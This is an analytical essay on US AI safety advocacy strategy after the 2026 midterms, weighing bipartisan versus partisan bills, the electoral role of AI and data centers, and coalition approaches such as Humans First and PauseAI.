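No environmental group could have won such a vote on the wind and solar credits. But senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. The ban had clearly lost by the time they voted, so its supporters, including Cruz, had nothing to gain by standing alone. Some of its opponents cared about children's safety online, others about musicians' control over their voices or the powers of the states. The opponents also only had to leave state laws in place, which is much easier than agreeing on a new federal rule. Trump tried another route that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

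### Weighing the two routes

Suppose advocates are comparing a bill that both parties support with one that only Democrats support, using invented probabilities. The cross-party bill has a 20% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 90% chance of surviving the next change of power. The one-party bill first needs Democrats to win the presidency and both chambers, which has a 30% chance. If they do, the bill has a 60% chance of passing, since Democrats might lack either 60 senators or the will to end the filibuster. If it passes, it has a 50% chance of surviving.

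| | Full control | Passes | Survives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party bill | Not needed | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| One-party bill | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |

The cross-party bill is twice as likely to become a lasting law, even though four in five attempts fail. The two routes would be equally likely to produce one if the chance of full control were 60%, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 is also 18%.

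A 30% chance of full control may be too low an estimate after these midterms. From 1994 to 2022, the president's opponents took the House at a midterm five times, and three of those times (2006, 2018 and 2022) they had full control of the government two years later. That 60% rate matches the break-even figure, but five cases are far too few to forecast from. The one-party bill might also be stronger, since it would contain fewer concessions. If it prevented twice as much harm as the cross-party bill, the two would be equally valuable at a 30% chance of full control.

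The calculation also changes if dangerous AI could arrive soon. Suppose the cross-party bill would pass in 2027 or 2028 if it passed at all. The one-party bill would have to wait until early 2029, when Trump leaves office. The table gives each bill's chance of being in force when dangerous AI arrives.

| Dangerous AI arrives | Cross-party bill | One-party bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 20% | 0% |
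| 2029–2032 | 18% | 18% |
| After 2032 | 18% | 9% |

If the danger comes before 2029, the one-party law arrives too late. If it comes in the following four years, the law is in force before its opponents can win back the presidency, so its poor odds of surviving don't matter. That period matters a great deal because *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites forecasts that put much of the probability in the presidential term that starts in 2029. But in the table, a law works fully from the day it passes, while an agency that has to hire experts and write rules might need two of those four years to do so.

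A party that expects to gain votes from an issue has a reason to put off settling it. In June 2026, advocates had to choose whether to support a federal bill known as GAAIA or wait for a Democratic Congress to pass a better one. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the bill would start to build the government capacity that AI regulation needs, and that waiting would lose time. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats signaled strong opposition because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly skeptical too.

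### The case for partisan champions

Garrison Lovely argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that advocates worry too much about party labels. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety. But he thinks politicians who take up a sufficiently popular and prominent issue make themselves look better without making the issue look worse.

His main evidence is that partisan pressure has moved Trump before. Trump backed down on tariffs and on the deployment of federal immigration agents in Minneapolis, both times under fierce criticism from the other side. The criticism hurt him because the policies were unpopular. Biden's handling of the border was also unpopular, and Republican attacks did not make him want a looser border policy out of spite. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record license plates, many right-wing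 users of X wrote that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

Lovely argues that Trump, who will probably be president for two more years, may be the only person who could freeze the development of the most advanced AI on his own. Lovely expects him to act only if the issue becomes far more prominent. That requires people with large audiences, and many of the largest audiences are partisan. Lovely favors funding groups on the right for the same reason. He doubts that many of them would refuse money from a donor who also funds the left, unless the donor was as notorious as George Soros or Charles Koch.

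This is a good argument about presidents. The Constitution gives Trump a veto whatever Republican voters think of Sanders, and his own statements on AI softened between September and early November, while Democrats were campaigning against him on it. But the tariff example is a poor comparison for AI. Trump paused his largest tariffs in April 2025 after stock and bond markets fell sharply, so investors and Democrats were pushing him in the same direction. Lovely himself expects Trump to see a freeze on AI as bad for the stock market, in which case investors would push him against one. In both reversals, Trump also dropped his own policy, which he could do alone and at once, whereas a licensing law would need Congress.

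The claim that a partisan champion leaves the issue itself unharmed is weaker. Most Republican voters supported the Green New Deal when they first read about it, and strong Republicans moved away from Clinton's position on global warming when he campaigned for that position. Lovely could answer that few people had heard of the Green New Deal then, while AI is already famous. But in a September survey reported in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far below the share who named the cost of living. People who have heard of AI may still have no settled view on how to regulate it.

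*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that agreement between the parties is unstable because hostile groups will keep trying to break it up, so advocates must keep finding champions on both sides. Lovely also wants champions on both sides, but the two disagree about whether a loud champion on the left makes it harder to keep one on the right.

Politicians who champion a cause also link it to their other causes, and in November several linked AI risk to inequality. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told supporters on election night that "tech titans" were building bunkers and warning that their own AI could cause human extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, promised to protect Americans' jobs and lives from "AI billionaires,"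 as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In the ABC poll, the parties differed more on inequality than on any other subject.

### Did AI help Democrats win?

Democratic strategists now see their differences with Trump on AI as an advantage. The Associated Press (2026) describes a conference in Denver where Rob Flaherty, a founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, said voters had not known whom to trust on AI at the start of the campaign but now leaned toward Democrats. His group spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. The data analyst David Shor told the same audience AI was a rare issue where voters in both parties embraced regulation. If Shor is right, a Republican could take up the issue too, and Democrats would lose their advantage.

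The election results fit the strategists' account. In NBC's exit poll, voters said by two to one that AI would do society more harm than good. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned against data centers and defeated Republican incumbents. The researchers who wrote for Talking Points Memo found in August that 48% of people who opposed a local data center planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, compared with 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

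But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with AI. They won the national House vote by 56% to 42%, the largest margin for either party in 50 years. According to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, about half of voters called corruption and the cost of living crucial to their choice, while fewer said the same of the Iran war or AI data centers. In a year like this, most Democrats who campaigned on any subject would have won. The August survey can't show that data centers changed votes either, because people who had already turned against Trump may have come to oppose data centers because he was promoting them.

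*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. The climate group Climate Power, which published the poll, wants Democrats to campaign on this issue. Even if the figure is accurate, a party that wins the country by 14 points will lead on most subjects, so data centers may account for only a small part of the advantage.

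CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Data centers were a major factor for more than half of all voters, though not the most important one. A Republican senator could conclude that he would lose few votes by ignoring his voters' opinion of data centers.

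Campaign spending doesn't provide a clearer answer. Public First, which wants stricter AI rules and has funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million and won 10 of the 17 congressional races it entered. The industry's group, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. It won 41 of its 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. It did better largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Party seems to have mattered more than AI policy. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans backed by Public First lost. The Republicans that Leading the Future backed in competitive races in Montana, North Carolina and South Carolina also lost.

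A better test would compare Democrats who made AI central to their campaigns with Democrats who did not, in districts that had voted similarly in 2024. If the first group improved more on the party's 2024 results, AI probably helped them. Researchers would also need to separate candidates who talked about power bills from those who talked about losing control of AI, since victories by candidates who focused on power bills would be weak evidence that voters support licensing models.

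Even if AI did help Democrats, the remaining Republicans may not feel pressure to change. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. That is most plausible for members in competitive seats, many of which Democrats have just won. The remaining Republicans mostly hold safer seats, where a primary challenger is a bigger threat than a Democrat.

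The Democratic victory also removed possible Republican partners. Jon Husted, who had sponsored a bill on data centers' utility bills, lost his Ohio seat to Brown. Mike Rogers, who had called for a moratorium in Michigan, lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive. Byron Donalds, who broke with Trump to support state AI rules, won the Florida governorship, but as governor he has no vote in the Senate.

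## Should advocates keep AI safety separate, join a wider movement, or build alliances on both sides?

After the midterms, AI safety advocates need support from at least four Republican senators and have fewer obvious Republicans to ask. Advocates disagree about how to respond. Some would keep AI safety separate from every other cause. Others would join a wider movement against the AI industry, which in practice means working mostly with the left. A few groups are trying parallel alliances, in which separate coalitions on the left and right make the same demand without adopting the rest of each other's goals.

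### Keeping AI safety separate

The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes "load-bearing" politics from "hobby" politics. Load-bearing politics covers whatever is needed to prevent catastrophe, such as licensing and treaties, and advocates have to take sides on it. Hobby politics is everything else, including their opinions on the Middle East, immigration and housing. The essay argues that voicing those opinions, whether or not they are right, reduces advocates' credibility with people who disagree. Because the whole movement shares that credibility, one researcher's posts about immigration could make it harder for another to get a hearing from a Republican senator's office.

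The essay proposes three rules:

- Safety organizations should take no positions on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

These rules separate AI safety from other causes, but advocates would still work with politicians such as Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, who will keep championing those causes.

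One commenter tested the argument on Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about climate change almost daily but also about child development, Palestine and petty disputes over terminology. The commenter never doubted that Stallman considered climate change an existential threat, and thought that anyone who fights for decades to save the world should spend some time making it worth living in. The essay's author replied that Stallman's habits had hurt his own cause, citing his resignation as president of the Free Software Foundation. But Stallman resigned in 2019 over comments about the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, which could have ended a career in any movement, so his case doesn't show that mild opinions about housing do measurable harm. In the experiment on the fictional Dr. Wilson, even politically charged topics had only modest effects.

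The commenter who regretted the safety community's distance from the left argued that the left already opposes AI, while the right has no comparable opposition. The reply was that much of the left opposes AI because it thinks AI is a scam. Someone who thinks AI doesn't work may want artists paid and data centers stopped, but has no reason to want licensing for models that might become too powerful.

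The policy analyst Anton Leicht also opposes a mass movement, mainly because he expects advocates for other causes to take it over. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that complicated ideas about losing control of AI won't draw large protests, so organizers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those people will commit to specific demands, but the useful demands keep changing with the technology. For instance, a movement formed around a limit of 10^25 computing operations for training a model would already be defending an unworkable rule.

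Leaders would also struggle to justify a new demand, because nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits and use the number of road deaths to justify both. Without such a measure, Leicht expects the more concrete causes to determine the movement's direction, and politicians to respond with laws that regulate AI but do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

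Biden's 2023 executive order is a partial counterexample, since it covered workers and civil rights and still required companies to report safety tests. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the order to advocates working inside government, so the order doesn't show which safety requirements would survive if unions and environmental groups led the negotiations.

Leicht also warned that opponents would use a funded movement to discredit genuine supporters. He thinks the Senate voted 99–1 to protect state AI laws because senators believed the public opposition was real. Some of it clearly was, including that of Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she objected because a ban on such laws would have undone child protections her legislature had just passed. Leicht published his warning in September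 2025, and within a year The Dossier was describing Humans First as a front for left-wing donors.

Leicht wants a mix of narrow groups rather than a movement, with each group speaking for one constituency on the AI issue it cares about. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are hard for other causes to take over and for opponents to portray as branches of a safety movement. But their members may have little interest in extinction risk, so someone else would have to argue for measures to address it.

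One reader told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht answered that he had never argued against public engagement, only against incubating it strategically. His position allows books and interviews, but not much of what political organizers do.

### Joining a wider movement

People who want to join a wider movement think AI safety is too weak to win alone, and its protests are small. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The same essay describes a randomized trial by the research group Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial is useful evidence about recruiting volunteers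 in Britain, but it doesn't show how American Republicans would react to the other messages, or whether someone who joins over jobs will later work for a law against dangerous models.

Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing half of Humans First until the group divided, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that persuasion will never match the industry's money unless safety advocates ally with constituencies that have power of their own. He thinks the people AI already affects most will fight hardest. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and to ignore safety advocates who stay out of politics. This is a good answer to Leicht because, if McCoy is right, the law would leave out extinction risk even if safety advocates avoided alliances.

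John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but wants to take "side roads" to the subject. The article illustrates his approach with an Ohio family. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a developer is building a data center behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would approach each of them about their own worry.

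Advocates who call those worries side roads may be accused of insincerity, though Sherman at least states his priorities openly. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* respects people who honestly fear extinction, but criticizes organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. A parent who joined a campaign about chatbots might feel used on learning that its organizers cared mostly about something else.

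McCoy replies that the worries have a common cause. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of a small group of investors and executives gathering enormous power and answering to nobody. In his view, the same companies decide, without asking anyone, to automate people's work and to build systems they may not be able to control, so people worried about wages and people worried about extinction want to stop the same people from doing the same thing.

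A shared cause doesn't guarantee a shared remedy, though. The table gives the likely effects of five proposals on each problem.

| Proposal | Companies' power | Danger of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training more powerful models | Grows more slowly | Falls while the ban holds |
| Licenses for the most powerful models | May grow, if only the largest companies can meet the conditions | Falls if regulators refuse unsafe models |
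| Breaking up the largest companies | Falls | May rise if more companies race, or fall if none can afford the largest models |
| Giving the public shares in AI companies | Moves partly to the public | Changes little, and voters gain a reason to want fast growth |
| Payments to displaced workers | Changes little | Changes little |

Only the ban clearly helps with both. The argument about corporate power is also incomplete, since a government laboratory could lose control of an AI system too. Concentrated power helps explain why companies take the risk, but not why the technology is hard to control. It is therefore a good reason for the two groups to campaign together for a pause, but not a strong one for safety advocates to adopt the rest of a progressive economic program.

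When partners want different remedies, the larger one usually gets its way. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns a very junior partner in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht's observation that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. Its main example is the data center moratorium bill. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective," shared its economic gains and kept it from raising utility prices. The bill defines neither "safe" nor "effective," so Congress could write a precise rule on utility prices and satisfy the safety condition with almost anything.

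This is a single bill with almost no chance of becoming law, so its sponsors had little reason to work out the details. One reader of the article thought safety advocates should respond by making more political deals with the left. The reader argued that Sanders can convince progressives that extinction risk is real because nobody suspects him of advertising the industry's products, and because his attention to environmental concerns makes him sound sincere.

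Progressives have their own doubts about safety groups. Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, has accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development." The reader knew progressives who cooled toward Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wants to regulate AI, after Anthropic began funding him. Adopting environmental causes might not win these progressives over if the money still comes from an AI company.

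A bigger movement also has more people who can embarrass it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him in 2025, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Radical groups can also help their moderate allies. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with drawing attention to home insulation and giving more moderate groups an opening. But Leicht points out that this works only when the public can tell the radicals from the moderates, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

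Some advocates go further than McCoy and call the left AI safety's natural home, because the industry has allied itself with the right and the left already favors regulating business. This argument fits party leaders better than voters, and a campaign that acts on it can make the issue more partisan. According to Blavity, the founders of the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee run by progressive organizers and backed by tech workers, want to stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. A Republican senator who wanted to license AI models could hardly appear with them.

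A reader of the article on McCoy and Sherman objected on practical grounds that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration. The reader cited Utah Republican Senator Mike Lee's 2025 plan to sell federal land, which Lee withdrew after a backlash in which Trump supporters played a large part. Garrison Lovely would disagree, since he thinks pressure from Democrats has moved Trump before.

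### Building alliances on both sides

The Alliance for Secure AI is the clearest attempt to organize the right around AI safety. It lobbies, trains volunteers and works with the press. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, helped build the Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. His wife, Randan Steinhauser, leads the Alliance's coalition of religious groups. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, she said that people who believe God made humans in his image have a moral obligation to fight for humanity. A pastor can make this argument without endorsing climate policy or other causes of the left.

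Brendan Steinhauser thinks Democrats have been quicker to see the political appeal of AI safety. He expects other Republicans to take up the issue eventually and to look back on Hawley and Ron DeSantis as the party's prophets. Shapira, who has voted for both parties, publicly identified as a Republican shortly before the midterms because AI safety seemed to be turning into a Democratic weapon against Trump. Nobody has measured whether any of this has changed a vote in Congress.

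Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, took a more confrontational approach at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The roughly 1,200 attendees included staff from the Trump administration. Miller began with human extinction, but said many people seem oddly unconcerned about it and spent most of the talk on what conservatives would lose even if humanity survived. He warned that superintelligent tutors would teach children the values of liberal San Francisco, machines would take every job and leave families on welfare, and AI companions would replace husbands and wives. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called for an immediate worldwide halt to superintelligence development. Miller demanded as much as any activist on the left does, but many people on the left would find his reasons offensive.

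Joint statements require less commitment from their signers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In March 2026 the institute announced a broader declaration of principles. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the declaration as the basis of a "pro-human" movement. Bannon and Beck signed again. According to GPS Daily's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, so did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen and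 the Congress of Christian Leaders.

These lists show that people can make the same demand without agreeing on a wider political program. But signing a statement takes little commitment. Neither document required Bannon and the teachers' union to support the same bill, or to give up any of their other goals for it.

Humans First tried to run both alliances inside one organization. It began in early 2026 with a left coalition under McCoy and a conservative one under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol. In March it held a town hall in a Manhattan church. Spitfire News reports that some of the audience wore merchandise for Zohran Mamdani, New York's socialist mayor, while Joe Allen, the former *War Room* correspondent, sat in a back corner.

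A month later Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer in charge. She explained in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint group was a great idea in theory, but that the left and the right use different language and work in completely different ways. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* adds that outside pressure seems to have played a significant role. Some of the critics who called the group a front had influence with Trump. Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan group. McCoy helped set up the left coalition as a separate organization but then left too, and by late summer it had not announced a director, so the right-wing half of this parallel alliance was operating long before the left-wing half.

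Humans First gained some allies by going conservative. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release, which is close to a licensing rule. *Fake MAGA?*, an article by Berrien in the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, still accused the group of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to set up protests against data centers.

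### Can the messages stay credible when both sides hear them?

Anything an advocate tells conservatives will reach progressives too, and each side may conclude that the advocate believes neither message. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* describes how policy groups with left-of-center values suddenly began writing about American supremacy after Trump returned to office. Republican officials noticed, and the groups lost their standing as neutral experts without gaining allies. Even a group that convinces Republicans may suffer for it when Democrats return to power, but Leicht thinks such groups will most likely alienate Democrats without convincing Republicans.

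This criticism applies much less to different people who each say what they already believe than to one organization that changes its message for each audience. Miller really is a conservative, and the Steinhausers really are religious. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions fears that AI safety will become a left-right issue but has no interest in pretending to be a conservative. A parallel alliance would let people who don't have to pretend handle outreach to the right.

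The messages must also be compatible. An alliance can tell churches that AI threatens human dignity and tell unions that it threatens wages, because both claims can be true. If it told Republicans that licensing would help America beat China, and told Democrats that it was the first step toward a treaty with China, one audience would eventually feel deceived. Diamond and Zhou's energy messages did not backfire across party lines, which is some reason for optimism, but none was as provocative as Miller's comparison with immigrants.

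The reporter for Spitfire News raised a problem that better wording can't solve. Almost everyone at the Manhattan town hall said they feared mass surveillance, but the organizers supported DeSantis's AI bill for Florida, which would require parents' permission before children could use companion chatbots. To enforce that, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, which can mean collecting adults' identity documents. Republicans would also run the agencies enforcing such laws, and many people in the room did not trust them to. Both sides used the same slogan about protecting children but disagreed about what it would lead to.

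Ordinary protesters may care less than organizers do about their allies' other politics. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize a July protest with Humans First against a New Jersey data center, heard from progressives who feared the group also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. More than 30 people still came, through wildfire smoke and heavy rain, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few knew much about Humans First beyond its name. But the crowd was small, its demand was concrete and local, and people who could not accept Humans First as a partner may have stayed home.

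### Organizations' rules on other causes

PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, has a written rule against partisan politics. Its statement of values says that AI safety is "not that partisan (yet)" and that members should not let their other political views distract them from their common goal. Another principle, "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires," means that members may worry about extinction, hacking or democracy as long as they all ask for a pause. PauseAI thus uses the helpful part of the shared-root argument without adopting the rest of the program.

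The rule covers less than the LessWrong essay asks for, because it doesn't clearly apply to what members post on their own accounts. PauseAI's *Protesters' Code of Conduct* goes a little further by telling participants to avoid statements that may undermine the movement's message or reputation. These rules may be hard to enforce. PauseAI Global (2026) describes a federation whose local groups share a message but have significant autonomy, so a chapter in a left-wing city could drift toward its neighbors' causes.

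PauseAI US, a separate organization, describes itself as a coalition of Americans of all political affiliations. Felix de Simone, one of its organizing directors, told Transformer that it welcomes anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons, and that the movement must avoid the polarization of climate change "at all costs." The international group has since cut ties with PauseAI US. The discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* shows that they split over public attacks on the character of people who work at AI companies, not over any outside cause, so a single-issue campaign can still divide over tone.

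Humans in Control (2026) calls itself cross-partisan and plans to question candidates from both parties in the 2028 presidential primaries. It discusses jobs, data centers and child safety as well as loss of control, and its long-term aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. In August it chose a new executive director, Jon Warnow, who cofounded the climate organization 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March, which gives him experience that few people in AI safety have. His background also gives opponents an example to cite if they want to repeat Trump's "same people" line, although the group has not endorsed any climate policy.

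None of these rules covers legislation, where a tie to other causes may matter most. In the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, one advocate suggested that advocates insist on cosponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse, and complained that the movement had ignored this advice from 2022 to 2024. Anyone can check whether an organization follows such a rule, which is much harder with a promise to be nonpartisan. But the rule also gives Republicans a veto over what the organization supports.

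### The strategies and the four kinds of tie

The three strategies differ most in which ties they accept.

| Kind of tie | Separate | Joined | Parallel alliances | Evidence for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared demand | Avoid | Accept | Share only the AI demand | Social justice measures cost climate policies conservative support |
| Shared organization | Avoid | Accept | Keep the two sides apart | Humans First gave up its joint structure within weeks of its launch |
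| Shared spokesperson | Ask spokespeople to stay on the subject | Accept well-known progressives | Use a different one for each side | Republicans reacted against Al Gore |
| Opponents' label | Can't prevent | Makes it easier to believe | Can't prevent, but conservatives can contradict it | Trump applied it to technology executives |

The evidence about shared demands is the most rigorous because it comes from randomized experiments, although these tested climate policy rather than AI safety. It supports leaving out measures that many conservatives strongly dislike, but it doesn't support leaving out all other measures.

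The evidence on shared organizations comes mainly from Humans First, which had unusually distant political partners and powerful enemies. An organization shared by a union and a safety group might last longer, because an organization is easier to run when its members already agree on most things. But it would also be easier to label as partisan, which would make it less useful for reaching Republicans.

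A spokesperson shared with another cause is the hardest tie to manage by rule. Nobody in AI safety can tell Sanders to stop discussing billionaires, and refusing his help would mean losing one of the few politicians who talk about extinction at length. But advocates can decide who else appears in public. If Hawley makes the same demand as Sanders in the same week, a Republican who hears about it has cues from both parties to weigh. This depends on whether Republicans are willing to speak and whether reporters quote both senators.
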